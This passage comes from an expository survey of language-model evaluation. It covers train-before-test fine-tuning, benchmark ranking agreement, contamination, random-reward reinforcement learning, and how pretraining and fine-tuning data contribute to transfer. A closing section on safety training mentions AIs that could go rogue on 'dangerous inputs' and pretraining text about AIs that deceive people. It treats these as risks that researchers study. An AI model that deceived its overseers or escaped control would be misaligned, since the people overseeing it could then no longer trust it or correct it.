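Only the gaps in the middle column were statistically significant. The newer models were better at answering with letters. A model that had memorised the test answers should do better under either method, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the lead. The models in all three rows were fine-tuned on the set of multiple-choice questions used for MMLU, which suggests that fine-tuning data must match the form of the task more than its subject.

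This extra training can change which models look best. Before it, every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2. Afterwards, the three families had similar scores for the same compute. Across all the models, MMLU rankings shifted by 4.8 places on average and by up to 16.

The method preserved differences between models, without which it would be useless. After fine-tuning, their MMLU scores still varied greatly, mainly because some models had much more pretraining than others. The equation accounted for about 99% of this variation, nearly all of it through compute.

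### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models show no sign of it but larger ones improve sharply, so that nobody could have predicted the improvement from the small models' results. They often cite performance on MMLU and GSM8K as examples. In the equation above, the sharp improvement begins at $c_e$.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions lowered this threshold to about $6 \times 10^{20}$, which the 410-million-parameter version reaches. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after it. The threshold for GSM8K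 also fell, from $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ after 320,000 examples.

On MMLU, the jump remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to the options. This counts against the competing explanation that accuracy hides steady progress because it gives no credit for near misses. The jump disappeared when they scored each answer instead of asking for a letter. The small models evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't express it as a letter, much like the partly trained OLMo model that stayed at chance on the lettered version of MMLU.

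The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on math problems can also teach the skill being tested. A small model that solves such problems only after training on hundreds of thousands of them may not have had a hidden ability beforehand.

### The same training for 61 models

The usual way to test a model is *direct evaluation*, with no further training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the alternative into a general procedure called *train-before-test*:

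1. Take a benchmark that has separate training, validation and test items.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same training items, trying the same few learning rates for each.
3. For each model, keep the version that does best on the validation items.
4. Test that version on the test items, with no examples in the prompt.

They applied this to 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pair of model and benchmark. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

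They then asked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing two rankings one pair of models at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree only on B and C, so $\tau$ is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

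The average $\tau$ between benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after the models received the same training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks rank a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs of models in the same order, so agreement rose from 76% of these pairs to 88%, which halved the number of disagreements. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five examples in the prompt raised the average $\tau$ only to 0.61.

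Agreement between benchmarks alone doesn't show that the new rankings are right. After fine-tuning, the benchmarks might all be measuring how easily each model can be fine-tuned instead of how the models originally differed. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured each model's *perplexity*, or how badly it predicts text, on documents written after all the models came out. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the rankings after fine-tuning well, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. The rankings must therefore reflect something already in those models. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

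After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor also accounted for more of the variation in scores (86%, up from 70%), and it rose with pretraining compute. This makes the high agreement less impressive, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and benchmarks easily agree that the largest models beat the smallest. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, $\tau$ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed on about 36% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable when models are close in quality. But people choosing a base model often compare models of similar size, and at that scale one benchmark's ranking still poorly predicts another's, even with equal training.

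### Potential and present ability

Train-before-test measures what a model can do after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. A school that wants to use a chatbot unchanged should care about direct evaluation. If one model scores 74% now and another 60%, the first is better for the school, even if both would reach 80% with further training. In a blog post about the method, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang also recommends direct evaluation for such users.

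The method also can't support a zero-shot claim, because each model trains on examples of the task before the test. It can show whether the difference between two zero-shot scores remains after equal preparation. This matters most to people who want to credit a developer's pretraining data or choose a base model for further training.

It is unclear how often direct evaluation would mislead such a person. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models' scores on tests like MMLU correlate only weakly with their performance on open-ended tasks after further training. By contrast, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes four base models that kept the same order on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, after fine-tuning on the same 70,000 examples. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so this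 is unlikely to be pure chance, but the paper treats it only as a consistency check.

### Can equal training distort a comparison?

Fine-tuning could also hide real differences between models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) reports clearly different perplexities for a set of models with 16 million parameters, but after full fine-tuning they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. The paper concludes that fine-tuning masked the differences. The differences may instead have been irrelevant to GLUE, or the models may have been too small to make use of them. With larger models, Zhang and colleagues found a strong link between perplexity and later scores, which suggests that fine-tuning preserves the main differences.

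Their choice of benchmarks, however, may have made the method look better than it is. They dropped 13 of the 37 benchmarks that had enough training data. Seven required the model to write its own answer. These were too hard for small models and took a lot of computation, because base models tend to keep writing until they reach the length limit. Another five were dropped because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning. Most of these models were very small, so the effect on the average may be modest. Even so, the 0.76 figure covers only benchmarks on which fine-tuning improved most models.

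The last benchmark they dropped was a version of PAWS. Under direct evaluation, its ranking of the models ran opposite to the rankings from 23 of the 24 remaining benchmarks, which they blamed on an unusual prompt. Dropping PAWS raised agreement under direct evaluation, so it probably made the method's benefit look smaller.

If contamination has let one model memorise the test items, giving every model the same training on other items doesn't remove that advantage, although the model may forget some of the test items during this training. Train-before-test therefore doesn't replace a search for duplicates.

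The choice of fine-tuning data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. This is a serious problem for reporting a single score for a model's potential. It is less clearly a problem for rankings, because the order doesn't change if a poor dataset lowers every model's score by the same amount. A test on one model can't show whether that happens.

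Letting each team choose its own training isn't a good solution. In a challenge for models that interpret brain scans, the organisers tested whatever fine-tuned systems the teams submitted. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) acknowledges that this made it impossible to separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of the teams' fine-tuning choices, engineering effort and computing budgets.

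Other methods use several measurements. *No Second Run* (2026) describes fine-tuning base models on the same data and testing them repeatedly during training to see how many examples each needs to reach a given score. It also describes testing a model in several ways and keeping the best result, much as OLMES does with two formats. This second method needs no training, but a model still benefits if its training included one of the formats. Changing the metric can also help. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares ways of testing base models early in pretraining and finds the probability given to the right answer much more informative than accuracy.

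The largest obstacles to train-before-test are probably practical. It requires either access to a model's weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning, and many of the strongest models come with neither. Zhang and colleagues reply that the fault lies with the providers, which is reasonable but doesn't help someone who has to compare closed models now. Many newer benchmarks also have no training set to fine-tune on.

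### Practice without a training set

Wang and Heckel developed a version that needs almost no labelled data, called *test-time reinforcement learning alignment*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first stage trains the model on one question whose correct answer is known, which teaches it the expected form of an answer. The second stage trains it on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. The model produces 32 answers to each question, and the most common one is treated as correct.

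If 20 of the 32 answers to the pencil problem were £1.80, the software would reward those 20 and not the rest. The reward for answer $y_i$ is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = \operatorname{majority}(y_1, \dots, y_{32}), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The majority answer can be wrong, and the model then learns to give it more consistently. The method works only if the model is already right fairly often.

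The procedure using one labelled question raised the correlation between model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. Its results were also stable, as changing the labelled question altered the score on MATH500 by less than a point, compared with 16 points from changing the fine-tuning data. For one small model on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while fine-tuning on the 600,000 maths problems took 32 times as long.

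The researchers then looked at models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason better about mathematics. In published scores, these models beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the two stages, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which its developers had trained to imitate the worked solutions of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. The procedure evidently doesn't erase every difference, and imitating a stronger model may improve a model in ways that brief practice can't.

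Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artefacts of task familiarity. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the 27 points come from published scores and the later figures from their own tests. Their results for a model based on Llama give some idea of how much this matters:

| Model | MATH500, published score | MATH500, after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
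| Fine-tuned model (Oat-Zero-3B) | 50.0% | 46.3% |

The fine-tuned model's lead over the base model fell from 49.4 points to 5.8. Nearly four points of that change came from a lower score for the fine-tuned model, which could reflect a different test set-up or harm from the extra training. The other 40 came from a higher score for the base model, so the main finding doesn't depend on why the fine-tuned model's score fell.

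Whether the original lead was an artefact is harder to say. The two stages are themselves a short period of mathematical training, similar to what many of the fine-tuned models had. But they use only one correct answer from outside, and all the other rewards come from the model's own majority votes, so they can hardly have taught the base model much mathematics. Some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random, which also suggests that the ability was already there. The base model still couldn't use that ability reliably without the extra training, so the fine-tuned models were better for anyone using them as released.

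Because the models practise on the test questions, the researchers checked whether they were just settling on answers to those particular questions. They split MATH500 in half, used 250 questions for practice and tested the models on both halves. Scores on the two halves were almost the same across a range of small models, so the models weren't just doing that. They did get used to questions of this kind, which is the purpose of the method.

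The approach can also show what models can do in a specialised field where labelled data is expensive. On a benchmark where models diagnose patients from their full records, choosing among four conditions, the small model Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. After practice that included one labelled case per condition, it scored 42.3%. The medical model MedGemma-3-4B went from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models did about as well as human doctors.

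The first stage was essential on this test. When the researchers skipped it for another small model, that model learnt to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority, so it earns the full reward. Majority voting is also unsuitable for writing programs, because two correct programs can look completely different.

### What a leaderboard rewards

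Equal training might also discourage developers from preparing for a test in the first place. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study this with a mathematical model of a leaderboard. The organiser first decides how much task-specific training, $\Delta$, to give every model. Each developer $i$ then chooses an amount of extra training for the test, $e_i$. The developer's payoff is

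$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i),$$

where $R$ is the reward for the model's position and $c$ is the cost of the extra training. The score that decides the position is $v(\theta_i, \Delta + e_i)$. In this model, $\theta_i$ stands for the underlying capability of developer $i$'s model, not for the lead of newer models as before.

Chen and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no developer could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, first place is worth 100 and second place nothing, and B's developer can overtake A by spending 10 on extra training. If neither developer does extra training, B's developer can gain 90 by spending the 10. A's developer can then spend a little to regain first place. B's developer has now wasted its 10 and would do better to spend nothing, but then A's developer doesn't need to spend anything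 either. Both are back to spending nothing, so this example has no Nash equilibrium.

In general, a stable outcome exists only if it costs each developer at least as much to overtake the next model up as the higher position is worth:

$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r \quad \text{for every rank } r \ge 2.$$

Here $e_r^{\text{req}}$ is the extra training that the model in position $r$ needs to overtake the one above it. When the condition holds, no developer does any extra training and the ranking follows capability. When it fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium. According to the paper's summary, current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but whether one exists depends on the rewards and on how close the models are. The claim is most plausible for tests on which the leading models score nearly the same.

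Train-before-test helps because once every model has had a good deal of practice, a developer needs much more to gain another point. The researchers estimated the effect by fine-tuning five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without any shared training, 18 extra training steps for one model were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, it would take at least 384,668 extra steps, or about three million examples. That number comes from extending curves far beyond the 3,000 steps the researchers ran, so it shows only that overtaking another model takes far more extra training after shared training.

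The proofs also need strong assumptions. Each model must have a single level of capability for the test, which all the developers know and the organiser doesn't, and scores must contain no noise. A more capable model must always do better with the same amount of training, and closing the gap must never get easier for a less capable model at higher scores. The Qwen2.5 results fit these assumptions, but those models come from one family and differ mainly in size. Models from different developers might respond to training quite differently.

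The theory covers a single benchmark, but many leaderboards combine several. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats such a leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are voters, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first.

The theory also treats a developer's preparation and the organiser's training as interchangeable. A developer who trained on the test items could gain an advantage that the shared training wouldn't cancel. Developers might also build models that learn unusually fast from the organiser's data. Chen and colleagues mention a related worry, that train-before-test may blur the difference between how well a model generalises and how well it adapts during the evaluation.

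## When a fine-tuned model succeeds on a new task, did the fine-tuning data teach it?

Giving two models the same extra training makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't show where either model got its ability. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on worked physics problems, and its score on a multiple-choice chemistry test rises from 40% to 60%. The model may have learnt reasoning skills from the physics problems and applied them to chemistry. Or it may have already learnt the chemistry from the pretraining data P, and the fine-tuning data F only helped it use that knowledge.

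### Three controls

A transfer claim like this one needs three comparisons:

- Change F and keep P fixed, to check that F has any effect.
- Replace F with a placebo, meaning training of the same length, procedure and format but without the content that supposedly did the teaching. Physics problems with the wrong solutions attached would do.
- Change P and keep F fixed, to check whether the gain depends on what the model already knew.

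The results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Pretraining data | No fine-tuning | Placebo | Physics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| With chemistry | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Without chemistry | 25% | 26% | 27% |

With chemistry in P, fine-tuning on the physics problems adds 20 points, but the placebo adds 15, so the physics accounts for only five. Without chemistry in P, fine-tuning on the same problems adds two points. The 20-point gain needed both the chemistry and the fine-tuning, so physics training alone was not enough to produce it. There is no correct way to split the credit between the chemistry and the fine-tuning.

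Changing P usually means pretraining another model, so most studies run only the comparisons that need less compute. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a substitute, in which a round of fine-tuning makes a target behaviour more or less likely before the main training starts.

### What pretraining is worth in fine-tuning data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did change P. Working at OpenAI, they trained models of many sizes on code in the programming language Python. Some started from scratch, some had first learnt from ordinary text, and some from an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this the effective data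 transferred, $D_T$, and found that

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha} N^{\beta},$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters.

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula estimates that pretraining on text is equivalent to about 140 million more characters of Python. That is nearly 500 times the fine-tuning data, and the researchers' graph puts it closer to 1,000 times. Crediting the model's Python ability to the fine-tuning data alone would therefore greatly overstate that data's contribution.

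A smaller exponent $\alpha$ indicates that the pretraining data is closer to the target. If $\alpha$ were zero, pretraining would be worth the same amount of Python data however much fine-tuning data was used. The exponent from text to Python need not equal the one from Python to text. The exponent $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of pretraining, which suggests that it depends on the network and the target. For pretraining on text, $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, so making the model ten times larger increases the benefit of pretraining about as much as using 100 times more fine-tuning data.

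Including other programming languages in pretraining helped less than the researchers expected. For a model the size of GPT-3 with almost no fine-tuning, they estimated that pretraining on text was as useful as 370 million characters of Python, and that pretraining on a mixture of text and those languages was as useful as 4.1 billion, roughly ten times as many. The exact ratio is unreliable because the estimate extrapolates their fit across two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data.

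The researchers also worried that the web text might contain some Python, in which case the apparent transfer would be domain overlap. Their larger models did about as well zero-shot as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so the researchers deliberately mixed in that much. They reasoned that if stray Python were the whole explanation, the effective data should double. It rose 4.5 times, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from text.

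This rules out only the simplest version of the worry. When mixed with text, the added Python was evidently worth about 3.5 times its own length. At that rate, stray Python making up less than 0.1% of the corpus could have produced the original result, and nobody measured how much Python the corpus contained.

The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models performed worse than models trained from scratch, an effect the researchers called *ossification*. The study also covers only one target, Python, and measures loss rather than success at writing programs.

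### Images that CLIP had already matched to their labels

Researchers studying domain generalisation fine-tune a model on some kinds of picture, such as sketches and product photos, and test it on another, such as pictures from wildlife cameras. This keeps the fine-tuning data well apart from the test data. But the leading methods now start from CLIP, which may have learnt the test domain in pretraining.

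Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how well CLIP matched each test image to its label before fine-tuning. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of its label. They scored the images in the five datasets of DomainBed, a standard benchmark, and discarded those below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, which often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy after fine-tuning began to climb.

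| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on other domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, a leading method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood scores 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images. Some of that drop is because the images are harder, since even the model trained on the test domain loses 15.2 points. The gap between the two models is a better comparison, and it grows from 6.3 points to 18.7.

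In the first row, CLIPood's average lead over CLIP without fine-tuning on well-aligned images comes almost entirely from the wildlife dataset. Across the other four datasets the lead is about half a point, so CLIP had nearly all of the ability before fine-tuning. On poorly aligned images the lead is larger, at nine points overall, so fine-tuning may have taught the model something. But the researchers chose these images for CLIP's low scores on them, so some of the lead could be a statistical artefact.

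The limits of fine-tuning are clearest on the wildlife pictures. On the poorly aligned ones, CLIPood reached 19.9%, while the model that trained on wildlife pictures reached 83.2%. So the animals were recognisable, but training on pictures from other places had not taught CLIPood to recognise them.

Teterwak and colleagues call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". These names are a little misleading, because the split reflects what CLIP had learnt, and a low score doesn't show that similar images were missing from P. Similarity to the nearest image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly, and many poorly aligned images show a common object that takes up little of the picture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of P more directly by training CLIP without drawings.

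### Transfer between languages

A model fine-tuned on a task in one language can often do it in another. Many researchers have assumed that fine-tuning on several languages makes this easier. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, tested this assumption by asking models whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "date" has different meanings in "went for a date" and "marked this date on my calendar".

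The multilingual version of their main model, XLM-R, did better than the single-language versions on one group of tests. But it had trained on 122,400 examples, compared with 15,100 for the English version, and on most of the languages in the tests. When the researchers trained every version on 8,750 examples, the multilingual version lost about five points on two of the test collections, while the English version lost less than one. When they also left the test language out of the multilingual training, the English version was ahead in all six comparisons, though by less than half a point in two.

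So the apparent benefit of many languages came from the size of F and its overlap with the test. Accuracy still varied a lot between test languages, and P seems to matter here. For XLM-R and another multilingual model, mBERT, accuracy in a language correlated strongly with the amount of pretraining text in that language. The correlation was absent on one of the test collections, and the researchers could not explain why. It also doesn't show that more pretraining text caused the higher accuracy, because languages with a lot of text online may also have better test data.

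Goworek and Dubossarsky could not pretrain new models, but MuRIL gave them a natural test case because it was pretrained only on English and 16 Indian languages. Fine-tuning MuRIL on French, German or Chinese examples improved its results in Hindi. Transfer to Hindi was stronger than transfer to English, even though the pretraining data contained more English than Hindi. The researchers credit the related Indian languages, which is plausible but means that the amount of text per language does not fully explain the transfer. MuRIL also learnt the task well in German, so in this case fine-tuning taught it to handle a language that was supposedly missing from its pretraining data.

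### Random rewards in mathematics

Reinforcement learning offers an unusually clean placebo. In the usual method for mathematics, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and software gives correct answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. Training then pushes the model towards answer $i$ with strength

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If a coin toss decides the rewards, they contain no information about which answers are right.

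In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. Its score on MATH500 started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. A team that ran only the first version would have credited all 29.1 points to the correct answers in F, but those answers added only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

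Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with random rewards. Qwen's different result evidently came from something in its pretraining, but researchers disagree about what.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that test problems had leaked into the training data of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and prompted it to continue. From this partial text alone, it reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The same test gave very different results on a version of LiveMathBench released after the model.

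| Model and test | Rest of problem reproduced | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

These numbers are hard to explain without contamination. To test whether contamination also explains the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training on them. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems and none on ten-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers ruined the model's performance.

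Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had only helped Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. But the new problems are not just uncontaminated; unlike those in MATH500, they are long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and the researchers had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with one that measured how close an answer was. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these calculations.

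They also found that part of the gain came from adapting to the prompt format rather than from better mathematics. The base model scored much worse when its prompt used the official chat format, which it had not been trained on, and training mostly brought its score back to the level it reached without that format. Wang and Heckel found the same recovery from an unfamiliar format when they gave maths models brief practice before testing. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat what the base model can do with better prompting, which requires no training.

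### Memorised answers or a useful habit

Shao and colleagues instead explain the gain as a shift towards writing code, which the model often did before training. Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to work out the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the observed gain.

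The researchers also directly changed Qwen's habit of using Python. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6. The gain from rewarding Qwen for correctly formatted answers disappeared when only answers that avoided Python were rewarded. But rewarding wrong answers improved Qwen's MATH500 score just as much when it had to avoid Python, so the habit can't be the full explanation either.

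The model also kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which memorised answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when the same problems came with a new story. And on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model was trained, the format, wrong-answer and random rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, far less than on the older tests.

Both explanations need some reason why a coin toss would favour anything. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a rule that keeps training steps small by limiting how far one update can raise the probability of a token:

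$$\pi_{\text{new}} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. Random pushes may therefore build up for text the model was already likely to write, whether Python or a memorised solution. Without clipping, the results depended on chance, with some runs improving and others getting worse.

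In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and they report that random rewards also improve Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

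The disagreement matters less for attribution than for interpreting the final score. On either account, the ability came from P and the random rewards taught no mathematics. But a habit of reasoning in code should help with new problems, whereas a memorised solution won't. The revised 2026 abstract of *Spurious Rewards* accepts that gains like these on Qwen may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

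### The same training at different stages of pretraining

The Olmo 3 team used random rewards to check whether its removal of test problems had worked. *Olmo 3* reports that these rewards produced no gain in the base model, which the team took as a sign that the removal had succeeded.

That reading may be too generous. Random rewards did little for OLMo 2 and Llama either, and Spiesberger and colleagues found many paraphrased test items in Olmo 3's data that the usual filters had missed. The result is more useful as a placebo test. If random rewards do nothing for a model, any gain from correct rewards must depend on the information in them. We can't conclude this for Qwen, because random rewards improved it too.

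Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined all three controls in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its pretraining and midtraining and gave each the same reinforcement learning, with either correct or random rewards. They used newly generated school maths problems.

| Point in training | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
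|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| After 3,896 billion tokens, at the end of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |

The same fine-tuning added almost nothing when applied early in pretraining and about 80 points when applied at the end. The later model had scored only 2.5% before fine-tuning, so its initial score did not indicate what it could learn. After five billion tokens of midtraining, training with random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

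The eight runs behind that average varied widely, with four ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the 12 midtraining copies tested, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points for only three copies.

Mao and colleagues also checked whether the later checkpoint did better only because it wrote better answers to learn from. They trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first midtraining checkpoint on the same two sets of answers, with the same random rewards. The midtraining checkpoint gained more on average from both, 4.5 points versus 0.6 on one set and 13.7 versus 2.9 on the other, so something in the model itself must have mattered.

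In one test, they replaced every maths question in the fine-tuning data with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one run still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Fine-tuning data that contained no mathematics could therefore produce a large gain in mathematics.

Leaked test items can't explain gains on newly generated problems, but domain overlap and task familiarity still could, because midtraining deliberately adds material aimed at particular tasks. The researchers also saw large gains from random rewards in Olmo 3 7B late in its midtraining. So neither the presence nor the absence of a gain from random rewards proves whether the training data was contaminated.

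### When fine-tuning extends what a model can do

Reinforcement learning may still teach a model new abilities, but it needs some correct answers to learn from. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is zero and the model doesn't change, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, fully controlled both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems requiring two to ten arithmetic operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

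Their main measure was *pass@128*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises the 1% to 60% improves its single-attempt score, but the model could solve the problem before training. An increase in pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, is better evidence of a new ability.

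Reinforcement learning raised the ordinary score on problems with two to ten operations but never raised pass@128. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but not impossible for the model.

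This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found no new ability mostly used standard maths and programming tests, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found new ability used unusual artificial tasks. But the cutoff of 128 is arbitrary. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of about 1%, so if fine-tuning made the model solve it reliably, that would look like a new ability on this measure.

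In another experiment, the researchers kept the reinforcement learning the same and varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting. Pretraining covered the first setting, such as animals in a zoo, with problems of up to 20 operations. The second, such as teachers in a school, appeared only in two-operation problems. Half of the reinforcement learning then used the second setting. The models failed to transfer their skill to it when it had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but at 1% they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

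So the models learnt to solve long problems in a setting where the pretraining data contained only very short ones, which is a real extension of their ability. But 1% of this pretraining data is about 100 million tokens, or about one per model parameter. It is unknown whether a much larger model would need the same share, the same number of tokens or far fewer.

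## Do claims that safety training generalises meet the same test?

Developers make transfer claims about their models' behaviour as well as their models' knowledge. In safety research, *alignment* means getting a model to act as its developers intend, even when another action would better serve the goal it is pursuing. Developers train a model on some situations and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to others, including some they can't test in advance.

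In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Testing a model in such a situation is too risky because a failed test could itself be a disaster. Developers therefore have to train and test models in safer situations, often staged ones, and infer how they would behave on dangerous inputs.

The three controls for other transfer claims also apply to safety training: changing the fine-tuning data, comparing it with a placebo, and changing the pretraining data. Overlap between pretraining data and a test usually raises a model's score, but on a safety test it may lower the score, because pretraining data contains science fiction and research papers about AIs that deceive people.

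### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could train future models whose work is too complex for them to judge. Their experiments at OpenAI used a weak model in place of the person:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a much stronger model on those labels.
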